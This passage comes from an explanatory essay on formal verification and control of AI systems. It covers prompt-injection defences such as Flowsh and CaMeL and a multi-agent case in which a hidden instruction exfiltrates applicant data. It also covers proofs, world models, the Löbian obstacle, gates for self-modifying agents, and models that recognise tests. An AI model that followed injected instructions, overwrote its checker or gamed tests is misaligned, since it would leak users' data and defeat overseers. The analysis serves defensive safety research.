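They tested Flowsh against an attacker who controlled everything the model wrote once the attacker's text had reached it. None of 40 attacks succeeded, whereas all 51 succeeded against an unrestricted agent. But Flowsh also reduced the agent's completion rate from 94% to 59% on office tasks, and from 78% to 62% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. When a simulated approver who never made mistakes reviewed the blocked actions, the rates rose to 88% and 68%. Real approvers are less careful. Users approve about 93% of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent,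 according to company figures that Kim and colleagues cite. *APPA* (2026) tries to reduce the need for open-ended requests by having the mediator work out which missing steps or approvals would make a blocked action acceptable.

These tests treat the model as honest until it reads an attacker's text. The policy let the agent send confidential data anywhere as long as the agent had read nothing untrusted. An agent with bad goals of its own could use this exemption to leak any confidential data it had. Kim and colleagues point out that users can remove the exemption, though the agent may then need more approvals and complete fewer tasks.

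Delegating work to other agents opens another channel. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database, and the second put a summary of the results into its request to the third. The third treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. To prevent this, the researchers send instructions and untrusted data separately, with the labels attached. This makes the agents less useful, but the loss tends to be smaller with stronger models.

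The mediator also can't judge all actions equally well. When an agent operates a computer by mouse, a click might open a file or delete it, and the coordinates don't show which. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers still couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could make an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so that the agent clicked on it while following a legitimate branch of the plan.

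Flowsh can stop an agent that has read untrusted data from changing protected files, but it can't detect a deliberate flaw in a program the agent wrote. That harm occurs later, when somebody runs the program. The company could put a second mediator around the finished program or require a formal proof with it.

### An adviser that only writes text

An adviser without any tools still affects the world through the people who read its text, because they have tools. It may therefore be harder to control than its single output channel suggests. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, which is reasonable for an assistant whose main risk is a bad tool call, but not for an adviser, whose only actions are its replies.

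A mediator can easily block an adviser's reply if it contains a customer's password in plain text, but it generally can't judge whether a proposed merger will ruin the company, because that depends on what happens over the following years. If the adviser understands the business better than everyone else, the mediator would need to be about as capable as the adviser to make that judgment. Withholding a reply is usually safe, but not when a surgeon has come to depend on the adviser and is halfway through an operation.

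The mediator can still limit how much the adviser says. A yes-or-no answer can lead the reader to only two decisions, but 20 such answers can lead to about a million. If a hospital let the adviser choose only among three treatments that doctors had judged acceptable for the patient, even a brilliant and malicious adviser couldn't get the patient an unacceptable one. But it could pick the worst of the three every time, and an honest adviser couldn't suggest a better treatment that the doctors hadn't thought of.

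## When does a proof about a model hold in the world?

The monitor that keeps an AI from driving into a wall relies on brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s². On ice, they might slow it by only 2 m/s². A car that the monitor allows to continue at 54.35 metres from the wall could then hit it at about 16 m/s, although the proof contains no mistake. The proof is about a *world model*, a mathematical description of the surroundings, that didn't include ice.

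### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should make such descriptions explicit. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the rule that the car never touches the wall, and the verifier's guarantee is the proof about the braking distance.

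The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should allow too many possible effects rather than too few. The AI can remain a black box, because the guarantee can be about its outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

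| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | none |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against ones people made | ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties |
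| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | rules that AI wrote and people audited in full |
| 6 | | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts |

Verifiers are rated on a separate scale, which runs from no quantitative guarantee to a proof that people can read. One system can mix levels, for example by using rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people it deals with. The bank's `transfer` proof needs no world model because it is a claim about numbers inside a computer. It is roughly at level 5 for the world model, since the total stays constant whatever happens outside the bank, but only at level 3 for the specification.

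### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme began in mid-2024 with three strands: tools for writing and checking formal models, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

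The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further £14.2 million for software developers to build the tools.

ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand in November 2025 and moved its £18 million to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities without the programme's help.

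ARIA also cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, AI had advanced faster than projected, which disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The new priority is cybersecurity. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. A further call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

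ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven theory projects as closed. ARIA features one physical application, a study of medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains, and is now testing possible uses with companies. This is groundwork for a guarantee, and the programme is due to end in 2027. The programme's software projects may produce impressive proofs, but their world models will mostly describe computers, so they will be weak evidence about whether the proposal works for drones or medicine.

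### Are the necessary models out of reach?

Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees were unrealistic for physical systems in the near term. He reasoned that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved how any engineered system will behave in the world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

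Dickson then argues that the necessary models and data don't exist. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines with proofs of safety. He objects that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could supply the simulation's starting state either. Mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain at that rate would need 1.4 billion terabytes.

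This objection is strong against a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, but Tegmark and Omohundro's examples included a narrower claim, that a machine cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it does so correctly needs very little biology. But the guarantee doesn't cover a new pathogen that an AI designs.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general complaint that the world is too complex to model, and gave several replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty. It can also leave people's behaviour unspecified, as the description of the bank did with the agent's choices, so that the verifier must cover every possibility.

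They also suggest that if an AI is capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an AI needs to understand only one way to cause harm, while whoever guarantees safety has to understand all of them. The AI may also have an accurate model that its overseer lacks.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, even though engineers still calculate with simplified models. So an imperfect model can be very useful, at least when nothing is trying to exploit its imperfections.

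Dickson also doubted that AI would rescue the proposal in time. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with the models and specifications. One of the proposal's proponents replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, released in November 2026, shows that this forecast was too cautious. But the Signal proofs, in which millions of machine-written lines rest on about 26,000 trusted ones, suggest that Dickson was right to see models and specifications as the bottleneck, even for software.

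His remaining objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they receive. If the machine had a hidden component or a manufacturing defect, the proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to that machine. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. The problem is worse for online services, because the customer never sees the machine.

### From a property to a machine

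In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) attributes the difficulty to gaps between four levels, from top to bottom: the property people want, the specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality.

For a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller, the property is that no patient gets an overdose. The specification might be that the pump's motor makes at most 50 turns an hour. The implementation is the pump's software, and reality includes the drug and the patient. A formal proof mostly closes the gap between specification and implementation. It doesn't rule out an overdose if a second pump gives the same patient the same drug, or if a nurse attaches a bag of twice the usual strength.

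AI may also make the gap between property and specification harder to notice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation can create false confidence, as the misleading Lean definitions did. The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Specifying that each action must be acceptable therefore failed to capture the intended property, that the task ends safely.

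*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof, and recommends testing specifications by fuzzing. For the pump, a tester could generate thousands of random treatment records and look for overdoses that the specification allows. This would find the missing two-pump case only if some of the records included two pumps. Ammann similarly expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

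Hatfield-Dodds is more sceptical. He argues that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Whether a formal model is worth the time depends on where the doubt lies. Everyone may agree on how a railway's signals and points work and still be unable to see whether some sequence of moves puts two trains on one track. A formal model is valuable there because the reasoning is long and easy to get wrong. If the question is whether a new molecule is toxic, almost all the doubt is about the biology, and a conclusion deduced from a guess about the biology is no more certain than the guess, even if the deduction is flawless.

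He also objects that even small language models are far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact are irrelevant. These objections count against proofs about a model's weights, but guaranteed safe AI can check outputs instead. He broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at some tasks. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

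### A proof that held while secrets leaked

The best evidence that formal verification works in physical machines comes from seL4, the verified core of an operating system. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, systems that used verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Ammann notes that one of them was a helicopter that carries people. The proofs stopped skilled opponents from exploiting the software, though they didn't guarantee that the helicopter would fly safely.

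The same system also shows how a correct proof can miss an attack. By 2013, researchers had proved that seL4 enforces confidentiality on one type of ARM processor, meaning that a program can't learn another program's secrets without permission. The proof covers information in the parts of the computer that its hardware model describes, but not how long operations take, so it doesn't rule out attacks that infer secrets from timing.

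Timing can reveal secrets because programs share a *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A spying program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, and then measures how long it takes to read its data back. A slow read means the other program pushed that data out of the cache. The pattern of slow reads shows which parts of memory the other program used, and this can depend on a secret such as an encryption key.

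In 2014, David Cock and colleagues measured such leaks on seL4, collecting 2,000 hours of observations. They studied the cache channel and a remote attack that timed the encryption library OpenSSL. Defences that had worked well on older processors were weaker on newer ones. These results did not contradict the proof, because the attacks used a channel that its model left out.

Spectre, a related weakness, became public in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor load data from an address that depends on a secret, then find that address by timing memory accesses. A proof about the official instruction set doesn't cover these discarded steps, because the instruction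 set's definition leaves them out.

Processors had worked this way since the 1990s, but the leak didn't matter until people looked for it, because ordinary programs had no reason to exploit it.

Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops seL4's proofs, completed a confidentiality proof for AArch64, a newer type of ARM processor, in August 2026. That proof also holds only under a published list of assumptions.

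### A system that looks for the model's errors

An ordinary system runs into errors in its designers' model by accident, at a rate that testing can estimate. Wind, for example, doesn't search for a bridge's weakest joint. But a capable optimiser that gains from an error will tend to find it, so the error rate under ordinary use can be a very poor guide to the rate under such an optimiser.

Suppose an AI runs a chemical reactor with 1,000 possible settings, and the reactor becomes dangerous above 200 degrees. A model predicts the temperature at each setting, and a verifier allows only settings predicted to be at most 200 degrees. The model is exactly right for 990 settings. For the other ten, it predicts 190 degrees, but the true temperature is 290. The model still looks very accurate, because its average error is (10 × 100)/1,000 = 1 degree.

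Suppose the verifier allows 500 settings, including the ten bad ones. An operator who picks one at random has a 2% chance of a dangerous temperature. Now suppose a run produces one tonne a day for every ten degrees of temperature, and the AI has learned to predict production accurately. The safe settings yield at most 20 tonnes and the bad ones yield 29, so an AI that maximises production picks a bad setting every time.

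| How the setting is chosen | Chance of a dangerous temperature |
|---|---|
| at random from the allowed settings | 2% |
| for the highest production | 100% |

The proof that the predicted temperature is at most 200 degrees is correct in both cases. The AI can cause an explosion just by choosing according to a quantity that is higher where the model is wrong. It doesn't need to want an explosion or know that the model is wrong.

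Choosing the plan that a model rates safest can lead to underestimating risk, even when the optimiser has no information that the model leaves out. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally risky, and the model's estimate of each plan's risk has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one point. A plan picked at random is as likely to look too safe as too risky, but the safest-looking plan will look about 3.2 points safer than it is, on average, because it is the one whose risk the model underestimates most. With a million plans, the gap grows to about 4.9 points.

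This weakens one of Dalrymple and colleagues' replies to the complexity objection. They calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/100,000 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 99%. The formula is valid if ε holds for the steps the AI actually takes. If engineers estimated ε from ordinary operation, an optimiser can make that estimate meaningless, as the reactor's AI does in a single step.

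To limit the danger from optimisation, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing to gain by pushing further. This helps when the specification is the system's only goal. In the reactor, the AI satisfies the temperature rule completely, and the optimisation pressure comes from its other goal, production.

### When a worst-case bound is enough

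The guarantee still holds under optimisation if the model's error is bounded for every action the AI can take. If the temperature prediction is never wrong by more than 5 degrees, the verifier can reject any setting predicted to exceed 195. Every remaining setting is then safe, however the AI chooses among them. The cold store proof worked this way, allowing for any disturbance within 0.1 degrees, even one chosen maliciously.

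A worst-case bound can be too strict to be useful. The reactor's actual model can be wrong by 100 degrees, so the verifier would have to reject every prediction above 100. If the reaction needs at least 120 degrees, no usable setting would remain. The engineers would have to improve the model where its error is largest, and they can't find those points from its average error.

They also can't establish the bound by sampling alone. If they measure the temperature at 100 random settings, they have about a 35% chance of missing all ten bad ones and concluding that the model is perfect. They need to measure every setting, restrict the AI to settings that someone has measured, or find a physical argument that bounds the error between measurements, such as one based on a limit to how much the temperature can change from one setting to the next.

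A valid bound on the temperature error doesn't rule out harm through channels the model leaves out. For example, the AI might act through the reactor's pressure, or through a message to the maintenance crew. Similarly, a more precise description of seL4's memory wouldn't have revealed the cache leaks. The verifier has to add the missing channel to the model or physically close it, but a more capable system may know of channels that the verifier doesn't.

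### Which harms can be specified?

Memory errors are about as easy to specify as any harm. A program makes a memory error when it reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it, and this definition is much the same for every program. The world model describes the processor. This is partly why AI could prove similar properties for hundreds of existing programs without people first having to agree on what counts as a crash.

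"The dose stays below a limit" is also easy to write down, but the proof depends on physical facts. Suppose the hospital pump delivers 0.1 millilitres per turn from a bag with 1 milligram of painkiller per millilitre, and the limit is 5 milligrams an hour. With these figures, 50 turns an hour are safe. But if the pump can deliver 5% too much and the bag can be 10% too strong, each turn could deliver up to 0.1155 milligrams, so the software should allow only 43 turns an hour.

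Worst-case bounds work well here because engineers can measure pumps and bags, and no part of the system gains from a large error. The bounds don't cover a bag of twice the usual strength, which would bring the dose to at least 8.6 milligrams at 43 turns an hour. The hospital needs a separate check for that, such as a barcode reader, which then becomes part of the trusted base. Doctors also have to choose the limit, and one that is safe for most patients may be fatal for some.

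"No manipulation" is much harder, because the same sentence, such as "Your sister would want you to sign", can be honest advice in one conversation and manipulation of a grieving customer in another. A definition therefore has to refer to what the listener knows and how the words affect their decision. One could define manipulation as influence that the listener would reject if they fully understood it, but to check this, the verifier would have to model what each listener would think under conditions that never occur.

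Leaving people's behaviour open, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, doesn't help with this property. If the model allows a listener to react in any way to any message, then any message might produce a decision that the listener would later reject. The verifier could then certify only an adviser that stays silent, which would be useless. Allowing for every possible error within the limits was less restrictive for the pump, which lost seven turns an hour.

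In place of the missing definition, level 4 on the scale of specifications uses a neural network to judge what counts as manipulation. The proof would then show that the adviser never sends a message that this network flags. But the network will misjudge some messages, and an adviser that gains from persuading people has a reason to find them, just as the reactor's AI found the ten bad settings.

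A company could instead prove a cruder property, such as that the adviser sends each customer at most one message a day and never mentions the customer's family. These rules are easy to state and enforce. They would block some manipulation, though a skilled manipulator might need only one message, and they would also block some good advice.

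## Does a guarantee survive when the system changes itself?

A proof about a program covers only that program, so it no longer applies once the program rewrites itself. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes AI agents that already improve themselves by editing their own code, testing the variants and keeping the ones that perform better. Better test results don't show that the new version still has a property proved for the old one.

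### Approving a successor one cannot predict

An agent that wants to replace itself with a smarter version can't approve the successor's actions one at a time, because by Vinge's principle it can't predict them all. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conclude that the agent has to reason about its successor in general terms. Its approval has to cover every action the successor might take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*.

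*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this question using *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple model in which an agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, can propose a different action if it supplies a formal proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid.

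This works well for ordinary actions, however clever or dishonest the suggester is. Problems arise when the suggested action is to install a new agent that works the same way.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the theory in which the agent checks proofs, such as standard set theory, and call an action "safe" if it is at least as good as the default. The successor will also act only on proofs in T. The agent tries to prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe:

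1. The successor's code shows that it takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
3. The agent can't predict b, so it needs this statement for every action the successor could take.

People who trust T accept the statement in step 2, but T generally can't prove it because of *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any theory T that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a theory proves "if T proves A, then A", then it also proves A.

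The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and add "A is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory can then prove that T doesn't prove A. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because T would prove A if adding "A is false" led to a contradiction. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves A.

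T can therefore prove the statement in step 2 only for actions that it already proves safe. To approve the successor by this argument, the agent would have to prove that every available action is safe, including the ones the successor is meant to reject. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Adding "whatever T proves is true" to T as an axiom doesn't help, because T could then prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe.

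### Putting off the button

The obstacle also protects the agent from a mistake. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

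This is called the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that fully trusts its successors falls into it, whereas an agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. The goal is a liveness property, meaning that the button must eventually be pressed. Each version relies on the next to press it, and no quantity has to decrease from one version to the next to limit the delay. Any way around the Löbian obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

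### Ways around the obstacle, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a descending chain of theories. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later theory be the previous one plus an axiom that the previous one proves only true statements. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another. Starting higher allows more rewrites, but somebody has to choose the number of rewrites in advance, and each version reasons from fewer axioms than the one before.

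Fallenstein and Soares report a better result for statements of the form "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove that the next is right about all such statements, so an agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. These statements are safety properties, and the sequence doesn't give the same general trust in liveness properties.

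*Parametric polymorphism*, from the same line of research, lets every version use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol K for an unspecified whole number and a weakened axiom of trust, under which any statement the theory proves about K is true of K − 1, provided K is above zero. If the successor acts only on proofs that its action is safe for K steps, the agent can conclude that the successor will be safe for K − 1 steps. If the agent's own step is also safe, that makes the K safe steps the agent had to prove.

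Every theorem of this theory is true whatever number K stands for, so people outside can read the result as covering any number of steps. But the agent can't even prove that K is above zero, because K might be zero, so it can't rely on a successor to finish a job by a definite date.

Other approaches use probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system of beliefs can assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with arbitrarily small error. This *probabilistic reflection* avoids Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares note that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form.

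*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. In the long run, it comes to treat its own later probabilities as reliable. But its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long they take to apply, so they can't certify a particular rewrite.

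One can also weaken what the agent believes about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem doesn't hold for them, but they also lack general confidence in their own beliefs.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set aside the proof-based approach and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. One of their theorems shows that an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its environment rewards only what it does and not how it thinks. The theorem doesn't address the original problem of trusting a smarter successor, because such an agent has already settled every future choice.

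Their more realistic agent makes each choice separately, which can lead it into traps. Suppose it must choose red or green twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it would have a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that coordinates better. The theorem for this agent has to assume that such traps don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Even a satisfactory theorem would show only that the agent's design is stable, and an agent with a bad goal can be just as stable.

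The obstacle matters for any system that uses proofs to approve its own replacement, though MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

### Can an algorithm predict whether safety will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma concerned fixed systems, but he also considers systems that change themselves. He describes self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He then proves, under some conditions on the rule and the property, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same status.

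Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system's next version will be safe, even given that the current version is safe, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

The first conclusion doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers on every input, and the change makes it answer only on input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every program that starts out safe. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the current program is safe.

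Other rules do cause the problem he describes. If a safe program runs some program A and installs an unsafe successor when A halts, predicting whether it will ever do so requires solving the halting problem, so no general method of prediction exists. His second conclusion also fails, because lasting certification doesn't require prediction.

### A gate that demands proofs

Suppose the bank's opaque agent may now rewrite the `transfer` function. It submits new code with a proof that every possible call keeps the total constant and leaves no balance negative if none was negative before. A gate outside the agent runs a proof checker and installs the code only if the proof is valid and establishes exactly that statement about exactly that code.

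We can treat the installed code and the balances together as the state of one system. The invariant is that the installed code has the required property, the total is T and no balance is negative. It holds at the start, and there are three kinds of step:

- A call preserves it because the installed code has the property.
- An installation, which takes place between calls, leaves the balances alone. The new code has the property because the checker accepted a proof of it.
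- A rejected proposal changes nothing.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls and rewrites. The agent might add a version that moves money between 50 accounts in one call, and the gate would install it. If the agent submitted code with the iToken's self-transfer bug, it could not supply a valid proof, because the statement it had to prove would be false.

The gate only checks proofs and rejects any change without one, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary change is safe. If the theory is sound and the checker works, every version it accepts has the property. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes. But he is too pessimistic about proof requirements when he says that checking each new version gives no general guarantee of correctness. The function's behaviour can also keep changing forever, contrary to his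 second conclusion.

His argument about supervisors fails here for a similar reason. He reasons that a supervisor weaker than the system sees only part of its behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the rest. He adds that a supervisor strong enough to see everything would itself be a general, self-modifying AI that needs verifying, so adding more supervisors always leaves the top one unverified.

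But the weak supervisor in this argument judges a system by its outputs on a finite set of inputs. A proof checker reads the code and the proof, and a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The checker also doesn't modify itself, so people only have to verify it once. The regress is a more serious problem for AI supervisors that judge systems by their observed behaviour and are repeatedly retrained.

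### What the gate needs

The argument for the gate assumes that whatever T proves about the code is true. T can't prove this about itself, so the bank's staff have to assume it, which makes it part of the trusted base, along with the checker.

The agent never has to prove this assumption as long as it can't replace the gate. If it could, it would need to prove that everything the new gate will ever accept is safe, and for a gate based on the same theory, that proof would run into the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still adopt a faster checker if it proves that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept, because that is a claim about two programs and not about truth. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar restriction on which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

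Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach is partly a physical problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) stresses that a real agent is part of the environment it acts on. An agent with administrator rights on the bank's server could overwrite the checker without submitting any proof. The old version must also stay in control until the checker finishes. If the new code starts running immediately, the bank has no guarantee during the check.

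The specification has to stay fixed as well. An agent that could edit the specification could replace the property with "2 + 2 = 4" and supply a valid proof. But a fixed specification can become outdated. If the bank decides to pay interest out of newly created money, the total has to change, and the gate will reject every version that changes it. People then have to write a new specification, which ends the old guarantee.

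Finally, the bank must be willing to reject good changes. A version of `transfer` might leave out the balance check because the bank's app already does it. This version could work perfectly, but nobody can prove that from the function's code alone. The agent then has to find a proof, redesign the change or drop it.

### Why not let a classifier decide?

A developer might prefer a trained classifier that estimates whether each change is safe, because it could approve good changes that lack a proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, under two conditions, such a classifier can't keep the total risk bounded over endless changes while approving an unlimited number of good ones. The conditions are that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the classifier uses, and that the permitted risk shrinks at certain standard rates.

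For a million proposed changes and a total risk budget of one, the paper calculates that a classifier can accept at most about 87 good changes, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier. The same figure of 87 comes from a simple case in which the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average. To let through only one unsafe change in a million, the classifier must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That threshold is about 3.75 standard deviations above the safe average, so only about 87 safe changes in a million pass.

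*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, reports that every classifier gate failed these requirements in experiments covering 18 configurations and three simulated robot environments. But how a classifier compares with a verifier depends on how many good changes come with proofs. If the agent can prove only ten of its million changes safe, the classifier lets more through.

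### Retrained models

Developers change most AI models by retraining them, which produces new weights. A robustness proof, mechanistic estimate, or test result for the old weights doesn't automatically apply to the new ones.

Part of a proof may still hold after a small change. The *Information-Theoretic Limits* paper proposes a verifier based on a *Lipschitz bound*, a limit on how much a network's output can change for a given change in its weights. Suppose a measured output is at least 1 unit inside its safe range for every permitted input, and moving the weights by a distance d changes that output by at most 100d. Any retraining that moves the weights by less than 0.01 then keeps the output within its safe range, so no new tests are needed. The paper gives such bounds for transformers modified by LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

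This still needs a proof that the original network has the safety margin, and nobody has one for a property like honesty. Ten updates that each move the weights by 0.001 could together use up the whole margin. Further changes would then require a new proof about the current weights.

Otherwise the developer has to test again. Three million tests without a failure support a bound of one in a million on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If a developer releases a new version every week and tests each one this way, the chance that at least one of the year's 52 bounds is wrong could be as high as 93%. For 95% confidence in all 52, each version needs about seven million tests.

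The number of tests grows slowly after that. A developer could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first version and smaller chances for later ones, so that the total never exceeds 5%, however many versions follow. The thousandth version would then need about 17 million tests. This is consistent with the theorem about classifiers, which assumes that safe and unsafe changes stay equally hard to tell apart. More tests make them easier to tell apart, at least if "safe" means a failure rate well below one in a million rather than no failures at all.

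The tests must be fresh random samples of real use. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of versions in which version t handles inputs 0 to t correctly and fails on all later ones. If the test set for version t is also 0 to t, every version passes all its tests despite being unsafe. Random samples from real use would expose the failures if the later inputs were common, unless the model could recognise the tests. Retraining may also make the model better at recognising tests, so the developer has to measure this ability again after retraining.

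The proof about the original `transfer` function still holds after retraining, as long as the agent can reach the money only through that function. If the bank's engineers checked that condition by having the old model look for another way to reach the money, they have to check again, because the retrained model may find one that the old model missed.
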